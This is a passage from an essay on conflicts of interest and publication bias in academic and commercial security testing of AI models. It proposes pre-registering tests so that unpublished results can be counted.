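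A professor who needs access to an unreleased model, or free use of an expensive one, has much the same reason as a contractor to stay on good terms with the developer. Some academics also work for security firms, as Tyler Sorensen did when he found LeftoverLocals. The second job can improve their research, but readers should know about it.

Academics also have an incentive, unrelated to companies, to report attacks that work, because a striking new attack is easier to publish than a finding that a system held up. This could make published research too alarming, just as clients' control over reports could make the public record of commercial tests too reassuring. Disclosing funding wouldn't correct either bias. Researchers and testers could instead register each test before it starts and later report whether they finished it, even if the details have to stay private. Readers would then at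 least know how many finished tests had unpublished results.
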